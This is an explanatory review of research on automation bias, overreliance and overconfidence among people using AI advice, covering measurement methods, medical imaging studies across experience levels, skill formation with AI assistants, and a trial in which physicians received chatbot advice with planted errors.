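# Overconfidence and Deference to AI Among Expert and Junior Decision-Makers

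## What deference and overconfidence are, and how they are measured

People in many occupations now make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI). A radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's classification, and an analyst may start from a summary written by a language model. The AI supplies a prediction, a recommendation or a line of reasoning, and the person makes the final decision. Psychologists and computer scientists who study these decisions often find deference, where people adopt the AI's conclusion without weighing the evidence themselves, and overconfidence, where people become more certain than the evidence justifies. Either can happen without the other, so researchers need to measure them separately.

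### Automation bias

Automation bias, the oldest term in the field, comes from aviation. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook a problem the automation fails to flag, despite available information to the contrary. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, takes its definition from Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

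The bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka used these definitions in *Automation*, a report to NASA on a simulated flight task. Students with an automated monitor did better overall than those without one, but they missed more of the events that the monitor failed to announce.

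Both errors also occur with prescribing software, a setting closer to present use. A doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a dangerous drug interaction because no alert appeared, and a commission error by withdrawing a suitable drug because of a false alert. In the experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software. Omissions are hard to guard against because a missing alert gives the doctor nothing to question.

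### Deference, reliance and confidence

Deference means letting the AI's conclusion settle a question instead of weighing the evidence oneself, whether or not the AI is right. Overreliance is narrower and means accepting wrong AI advice. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a doctor dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis, an example from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024). Some researchers, including Warren, Shklovski and colleagues in *Show me the evidence* (2026), also count handing over a decision that a person ought to make as overreliance, but experiments mostly measure whether people accept wrong advice.

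All three terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that behavior may not reflect. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

Deferring to an AI can be correct even when the AI is no more accurate overall than the person it advises, provided the person can tell when to follow it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 participants answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice, and their average accuracy rose from 55% to 73%. The gain depended on how well the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants reached 67% with an AI that was right 66% of the time but whose confidence did not separate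 right from wrong. They reached 78% with an equally accurate AI whose confidence separated them almost perfectly, and also with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had equally informative confidence.

People may reject an AI system's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement, because they have seen the system err or because they overrate themselves. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In other experiments, people prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's, so we can't safely assume either tendency in advance.

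Overconfidence, which is distinct from deference, means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. A person can be overconfident in a conclusion that happens to be true, or can follow wrong advice while suitably doubting it.

### Counting decisions

Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, a design that psychologists first built to study human advice. A participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which took such a two-step or multi-step approach. Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people or crowd workers, so methods for measuring reliance are more developed than evidence about how professionals behave.

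A hypothetical example shows what researchers count. An insurance examiner classifies 40 claims as genuine or false, first alone and then while seeing an AI's verdict on each. The AI is right on 30 of the 40.

| Examiner's first answer | AI's verdict | Claims | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

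The rate of accepting wrong advice is the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the examiner's final answer matches. Here it is 5 out of 10, or 50%. But in two of those five cases the examiner had already made the same mistake alone, so the AI's advice didn't change the answer.

A second measure removes that overlap by counting only the cases where the examiner was right at first and the AI was wrong. Wrong advice overturned the examiner's correct judgement in 3 of these 8 cases, or 37.5%. Many papers report the complement, here 62.5%, and call it relative self-reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces Schemmer and colleagues' definition of relative self-reliance, along with that of its counterpart, relative AI reliance, which is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after right advice. The examiner corrected 9 out of 12,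 or 75%.

Published overreliance rates depend on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the number of correct answers overturned by the number of initial disagreements with the AI. That would give the examiner 3 out of 20, or 15%. The same decisions on the same claims can therefore produce an overreliance rate of 50%, 37.5% or 15%. Another common measure, the switch fraction, is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Here it is 60%, which combines nine corrections with three changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

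Researchers also disagree about what counts as good use of advice. Raees and Papangelis hold that a person who follows an accurate system on everything is not relying on it appropriately, because that person merely complies and cannot tell good advice from bad. Others consider only whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone. In the example, the examiner alone is right on 26 claims (65%), the AI on 30 (75%), and the examiner with the AI on 32 (80%). Had the examiner followed every verdict without having to judge any of them, the score would have been 75%, ten percentage points better than working alone. Full deference is the most accurate policy for someone who cannot tell the AI's good verdicts from its bad ones, but it falls well short of the 38 claims (95%) on which at least one of the two was right at the start.

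### Weight of advice and anchoring

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects a repair to take 20 days, an AI estimates 30, and the planner settles on 24. The weight given to the AI's advice is (24 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.4. Zero means the planner ignored the advice, and one means the planner fully adopted it. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so researchers cannot calculate a weight.

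Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the estimates of advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% for neutrally described advisers and 48% for those who sounded expert. Averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy, so 0.5 is a sensible weight for an adviser about as good as oneself. By that standard, people mostly give advice too little weight. But the right weight rises with the adviser's quality, so the planner's 0.4 could be too low or too high, depending on how well the AI estimates repairs.

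In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) calculated the best possible use of advice on each trial. Their 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers of differing accuracy and confidence. Participants adjusted to the adviser they had, but they gave their own judgement too much weight and missed the most potential benefit when the adviser was good. Telling them how they compared with the adviser did not eliminate this bias.

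That is solid evidence against the idea that people simply obey machines, but it is limited because these advisers gave only a direction and a confidence level, not an argument. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes one explanation for discounting, which is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. A chatbot, however, writes out its reasons at length. The review *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language strengthens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

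Another explanation is anchoring, in which the first number or opinion people see pulls their later judgement towards it. In a judge-advisor experiment, the first number is the participant's own, and participants stay too close to it. At work, the AI's output often comes first. A teacher may see "AI content: 87%" in a detection report before reading the student's essay, and *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* gives reasons to expect that figure to act as the anchor. The standard laboratory procedure may therefore understate deference in workplaces where people do not write down their own answer before seeing the AI's.

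All of these measures are harder to apply to conversations with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a long exchange has no single moment of acceptance, and that a user may adopt a model's argument while rejecting its recommendation, or the reverse. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text the user keeps in the final version, and whether the user checks sources. These measures are not yet as well established as the simple rates, which is one reason chatbot experiments still tend to use questions with known answers.

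### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated analyst assigns 80% to each of 50 claims, about 40 of them should turn out true. If only 30 do, the analyst is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A single false claim is very weak evidence of overconfidence, since even a well-calibrated analyst would expect about one in five of these claims to be false.

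A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who says "70%" about every question and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though their confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

A person who uses AI needs to be calibrated about two things. The first is their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people with AI scored higher than people working alone but still overestimated their results by a significant margin. Recording only the scores would have shown the improvement but missed the overconfidence.

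The second is the AI's answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with the probability that readers assigned after seeing its explanation. Readers generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The models were early ones (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o), so the size of the gap is out of date, but the method applies to any system that explains itself in prose.

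### The strength of evidence

Calibration compares confidence with results after the fact. Judging beforehand how confident to be requires a measure of how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help decide whether the claim is true, while a ratio of 100 comes close to settling many questions.

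For example, a compliance officer might think there is a 10% chance that a supplier falsifies its safety tests. A former technician then writes to the officer that the dates on some test certificates do not match the days the test rig ran. Letters like this are about twice as common for suppliers that falsify tests as for honest ones, which also have aggrieved former staff, so the likelihood ratio is 2.

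Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 2 doubles these to 2 to 9, and 2 / (2 + 9) is about 18%. Counting suppliers gives the same answer. Of 100 suppliers like this one, 10 falsify and 90 do not. If letters arrive about 4 of the 10 and 18 of the 90, then 4 of the 22 letters, or about 18%, concern a falsifier.

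The officer then asks an AI system for a memo, which lists three findings: a person with direct access to the laboratory has raised concerns; certificate dates reportedly conflict with the rig's schedule; and the reported conflict affects safety tests. All three statements are true, but they come from the same letter. A reader who treats them as independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, multiplies by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

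| How the reader treats the evidence | Multiplier | Odds | Chance of falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | none | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One letter | 2 | 2 to 9 | about 18% |
| Three independent findings | 8 | 8 to 9 | about 47% |

The second and third multiplications are wrong. Ratios can be multiplied only when each measures what a finding adds to those before it. Once the officer has the letter, the other two findings are certain to follow from it whether or not the supplier is honest, so each has a ratio of 1 and the combined ratio stays at 2. If an unconnected inspector had made a separate complaint, also with a ratio of 2, the odds would have become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

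Real readers do not compute odds, and they do not all err in this direction. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people revising probabilities sometimes give their starting estimate too much weight and sometimes neglect it, with no consistent bias either way. A reader who counts the letter three times would arrive at 47%, but experiments would have to measure how often readers do this.

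The memo makes no recommendation, so the officer did not accept wrong advice, and a fact-check would find no false statements in it. The error is one of calibration. It would become apparent only over many such memos, when about 18% of the suppliers to which readers had assigned a 47% chance of falsifying their tests turned out to be doing so.

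## Medical image readers: how experience changes deference

Medical imaging is a good field for studying how experience changes deference to AI because a scan or tissue slide often has a known answer, and readers at every stage of training do the same work. The method came from aviation research, whose first participants were not experts.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the simulated flight experiment that also appears in Skitka's NASA report. The 80 participants, all undergraduates, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that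 the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any instruction against another part of the screen.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On the other 88 events, the aid raised correct responses from 71.9 to 83.0.

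The students who used the aid followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%. Blind faith therefore does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, and neither did ordering students to verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

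Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots of computerized aircraft similar opportunities for error. Those who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer mistakes. Pilots in the study were also likely to "remember" cues that had not been present. Experts know which signs should accompany a real warning, so they may be especially able to fill in missing ones from memory.

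### Two studies of mammograms

In breast screening, computer-aided detection software marks suspicious regions on a mammogram so that the reader does not overlook them. Taylor and colleagues had 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without such software; 60 of the mammograms showed cancers. They found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed the data to see whether effects in opposite directions had cancelled out in the average.

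The researchers measured each reader's skill as the share of cancers caught minus the share of healthy cases wrongly recalled for tests. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of less than one cancer per reader. The six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers, a loss of about two per reader. Without the software, the six had found 40% of the difficult cancers and the other 44 had found 29%, so the loss exceeded their 11-point lead.

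The software had correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers. Skilled readers may have searched less thoroughly where they saw no mark, which would be an omission error like those of the students in the simulator. This explanation remains uncertain, because when Povyakalo and colleagues analyzed the correctly marked cancers separately from the others, they found no significant effect on the six readers in either set.

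The size of the loss is also uncertain. The researchers divided the readers into two groups after seeing the results, and six people is a very small sample. People picked for their high scores also tend to score lower the next time, because luck contributed to their first result. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect because skill did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers caught, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08). Two further experiments by the same researchers provide better evidence of a loss. They used mammograms with an unusually large share of wrong marks, and readers caught fewer cancers with the software than without it.

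In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a stronger kind of advice by showing 27 radiologists a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images and guiding follow-up. The radiologists believed that an AI had produced the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2023) gives the size of each experience group and reports that the most experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in practice.

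| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at every level of experience rejected about one right suggestion in five. The very experienced group accepted wrong suggestions less often than the others did, so its members had some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, not just a greater reluctance to accept any suggestion. They still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

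The inexperienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions from the supposed AI and also rejected correct ones. Copying every suggestion on the 40 test mammograms would have given 28 right answers, or 70%. If the rates in the table hold for those 40, the inexperienced group scored about 62% and the very experienced group about 71%. That would mean the inexperienced group did worse than if they had copied every suggestion, and the very experienced group gained almost nothing by using their own judgement.

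These figures do not predict what happens in a hospital. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the experiment measured responses to purported advice, not to a working product. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which gave readers many more chances to be misled than a good system would. Because the radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion, nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misclassified on their own.

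### Estimating tumor cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did collect unaided readings. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests work only on samples with enough tumor DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment.

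The group consisted of 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician who worked with pathology samples. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years of experience. They made estimates for 20 images on their own and then, after a two-week break, for the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

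The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The statistical model that best summarizes their final estimates gives a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, which is more than people usually give to advice. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far as when it was better.

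One form of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumor cells. Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected an error 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 cases give the automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560).

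That rate is much lower than the mammography results, but its denominator includes every image on which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it doesn't measure how likely an expert is to give in to wrong advice. The 67 moves did more harm than good, even though the AI reduced the average error. This is possible because an estimate can get closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line, while a small error near the line can change the verdict.

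Some of the 38 reversals may not have been caused by the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumor cells are notoriously inconsistent, and no comparison group estimated the images twice without AI. Such a group would have shown how often experts' estimates cross the cutoff on a second look anyway.

Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But the wrong answers were further from the truth under pressure, with a mean error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases. They have firmer evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

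More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. The most experienced band was therefore about 0.18 below the least experienced, although the latter had only two people. The measure does not distinguish good advice from bad, so part of the difference may be underreliance, as the researchers acknowledge.

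Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimate followed the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident in their answer while using the AI had followed it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when the AI was present. Agreeing with the AI may have reassured experts, or confidence in the AI may have led them to agree, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, an expert's confidence after seeing the AI's estimate is weak evidence that the expert checked it.

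### Juniors gain more and lose more

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared three residents, three general radiologists and three specialists in brain imaging. Each read 20 scans for aneurysms, which are artery bulges that can burst. Half the scans included a false alarm from a commercial AI system.

Without the AI, the residents rated the artery segments behind these false alarms as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI, they did so in seven. They recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false alarms with the AI, compared with nine without it. The specialists gave the "certainly free" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

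The same residents gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. The specialists found 94% alone, which left little room for improvement. Taking the AI away to protect the residents from false alarms would cause them to miss nearly a third of the aneurysms.

The specialists seemed immune only to false alarms, though. An expert can assess a spot that the software wrongly marks, but nothing directs the expert to an abnormality that the software misses, and it missed most of the difficult cancers in the mammogram study. Many readers in the study by Kim and colleagues trusted that the AI had been tuned to catch everything and showed little concern about what it might miss.

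Experts can also go wrong by resisting good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes doctors examining Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When the AI's advice was right, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, while non-experts were more likely to use the advice to correct a mistake.

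Experts sometimes gain a lot from AI too. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of air leaking around the lung, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI help. The researchers concluded that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard".

The difference between juniors and seniors is still hard to measure. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules, reports that AI help raised the share of nodules found by 17.4 percentage points for juniors and 11 points for seniors. But the figure for seniors comes from a single study, and the studies defined "junior" differently, so the researchers warn against comparing the two figures.

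### Why juniors accept more wrong advice

A junior can accept more wrong advice than a senior without being more gullible. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of scans that are either normal or abnormal. A junior working alone is right on 60% and a senior on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Over 100 scans, the disagreements would turn out like this:

| Reader | Disagreements with the AI | AI is right | Reader is right |
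|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 46 | 28 | 18 |
| Senior | 38 | 14 | 24 |

When the junior disagrees with the AI, the AI is more likely to be right. Always deferring raises the junior's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but it also means accepting all of the AI's wrong answers. The senior does better by keeping their own answer. If the AI were right on 90% of scans, it would be right in 18 of its 26 disagreements with the senior, and the senior should defer too. A high rate of accepting wrong advice may therefore result from a sensible policy for someone with little else to rely on, and does not prove bad judgement.

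This calculation applies only if the junior has already formed an opinion. The AI's answer may come first, as in Kim and colleagues' study, where readers were instructed to look at the AI's markings before the original images. An experienced reader can still quickly form a separate impression, but a beginner may have none to compare with the AI's and so may never notice a disagreement.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of doctors using an AI system in kidney medicine and obstetrics, raises the same concern. The researchers fear that junior doctors, who are still developing their own diagnostic reasoning, will treat the AI's output as a verified conclusion rather than a hypothesis. They infer this risk from watching doctors use the system and did not measure how often such errors occur.

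Juniors may also become more confident without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents could revise their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, it was sometimes because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

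### Why skill does not give immunity

An expert can reject a bad suggestion only after noticing that it is bad. Many errors happen earlier, when the expert decides where to look. A radiologist who could recognize a faint tumor will still miss it if they only glance at a region the software left unmarked, and the software tends to miss the same cancers that people find difficult. In the mammogram study by Povyakalo and colleagues, the software caught 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, where the best readers had the most to contribute.

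Experts may also be unable to tell that advice has influenced them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as the students', even though the agents averaged seven to nine years of experience. The students admitted this influence, while the agents mostly denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features and their own professional judgement.

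The experiment involved no AI, and valuing a house is different from reading a scan. But it gives a reason to doubt experts who say they considered the AI's answer and then made up their own minds. Requarth argues that expertise teaches people to recognize a wrong suggestion, but not to notice when their view of the whole problem has shifted, which is a separate skill. The mammography results fit that argument but do not test it, because the researchers measured the readers' decisions and not whether the readers felt influenced.

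The advice in these imaging studies was a mark, a category or a number. A physician who consults a chatbot also receives an argument for the advice, so even an expert has more to evaluate.

### Learning to check

The senior's advantage comes from years of practice, much of it unaided. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help hinders people from acquiring such skill. They randomly assigned 52 software developers to complete two programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used a code library new to all of them, Trio, which runs several operations at once. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, what pieces of code did and why others failed.

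Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who didn't averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on debugging, which developers need to find mistakes in AI-written code. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided. The researchers think this is how they learned.

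Results also varied with how the developers used the assistant. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65%. Four had it write everything and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors. They had the lowest average, 24%, and were also the slowest. Two had it write the code and then questioned it about the result, and they averaged 86%. But the groups are tiny and the developers chose these methods themselves, so better learners may have asked better questions.

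Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They were beginners only with Trio. The trial is therefore also a warning for senior professionals, who become beginners again whenever they take up an unfamiliar tool or method.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap would last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) has a slightly longer follow-up of 48 hours. By then, 65% of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program, compared with 45% of those who had used it. In the AI group, 41% could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

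*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, compares the developer trial with one by Contractor and Reyes that found a gain instead of a loss. In that trial, 211 people took supervised tests, and access to an AI assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. The review also covers trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The evidence that explanations and finished answers have different effects is much stronger than the evidence on whether AI help is harmful overall.

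For a junior who must learn to check an AI, this suggests attempting the task first and then asking why the AI's answer differs. The attempt gives the junior the independent estimate that beginners lack, and asking about the difference helps them learn from it. This takes longer, and workplaces that adopt AI to save time may not allow it.

Supervisors may not notice that a junior has stopped learning. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is an interview study about junior software developers. In 12 of its 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax, libraries and implementation because AI already answered those questions. Seniors used to learn from such questions what a junior did not understand.

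Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their AI-assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone. A hospital or software company that wants to know whether a junior can catch an AI's mistakes would therefore have to test that junior without the AI, rather than rely on the finished work.

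## Physicians given wrong advice by a chatbot, and the case for deferring

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave physicians chatbot advice, some of which was wrong. These physicians did markedly worse than those who received sound advice. In other trials, physicians had an accurate AI and still scored below it, partly because they rejected advice they should have taken.

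### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

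The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
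|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from the researchers' statistical model and are larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. In the preprint, the 95% confidence intervals are 8.3 to 19.7 points for the reasoning score and 10.0 to 26.6 points for the top diagnosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

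The two measures overlap heavily. For each case, physicians listed three diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The registry entry gives 18 points for the best choice of most likely diagnosis and at most one point for any other item. If each diagnosis could earn one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence, a case was worth 30 points, and the top diagnosis accounts for about three-quarters of the raw gap in the reasoning score. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, gave the same answer only two points. The trial therefore provides much stronger evidence about which diagnosis physicians chose than about how they reasoned.

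The averages also understate how much the errors lowered physicians' scores, because the advice was sound in half of the second group's cases. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group must have scored about 62% on the three cases with errors, 23 points below the first group's average. The loss was probably even larger among physicians who read the faulty advice, since some never consulted ChatGPT.

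The training clearly did not make physicians immune. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because the trial had no untrained group.

### The same errors from another source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms a physician's reasoning whatever its source. A misleading referral letter or a mistaken colleague could also have lowered the scores. In their view, the trial shows that bad advice leads to bad diagnoses, but not that physicians were more likely to accept the advice because it came from a chatbot.

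The design supports their objection. Both groups in Qazi and colleagues' trial had ChatGPT and differed only in whether its advice contained planted errors. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would need a third group given the same errors in the same words, attributed to a senior colleague. They would also need a fourth group given the unaltered advice, attributed to that colleague, in case physicians respond differently to good advice from a person.

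Suppose the errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points when they believed that ChatGPT had written them, and by ten when they believed that a colleague had. Ten points of the drop would then be the usual effect of wrong information, and the other four would come from believing that ChatGPT wrote it. The drop could also be larger with the colleague, if physicians trust people more than chatbots. A group given no advice would separately test whether physicians with partly wrong advice do worse than physicians with none.

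The objection disputes only the cause of the errors. The result still fits the usual definition of automation bias, because the case descriptions contained information that contradicted the wrong advice, and the definition does not require people to follow machines more readily than they follow each other. A hospital has reason to prevent the errors whatever their cause. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, tested one way to do so.

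### Labels that the outcomes contradicted

Physicians might correct an AI more readily if they could see the results of following it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered.

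The drug worked on both groups in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, and had no effect on either group in the second, which had 118. The labels were therefore meaningless.

| | Drug that worked | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
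| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The effects were large. Cohen's d, calculated here as the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between physicians, was 0.91 and 0.95 for the decision to treat and about 0.7 for the effectiveness ratings in both experiments. In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable this AI seemed. Neither predicted how often physicians treated patients, so general enthusiasm for AI does not explain the result.

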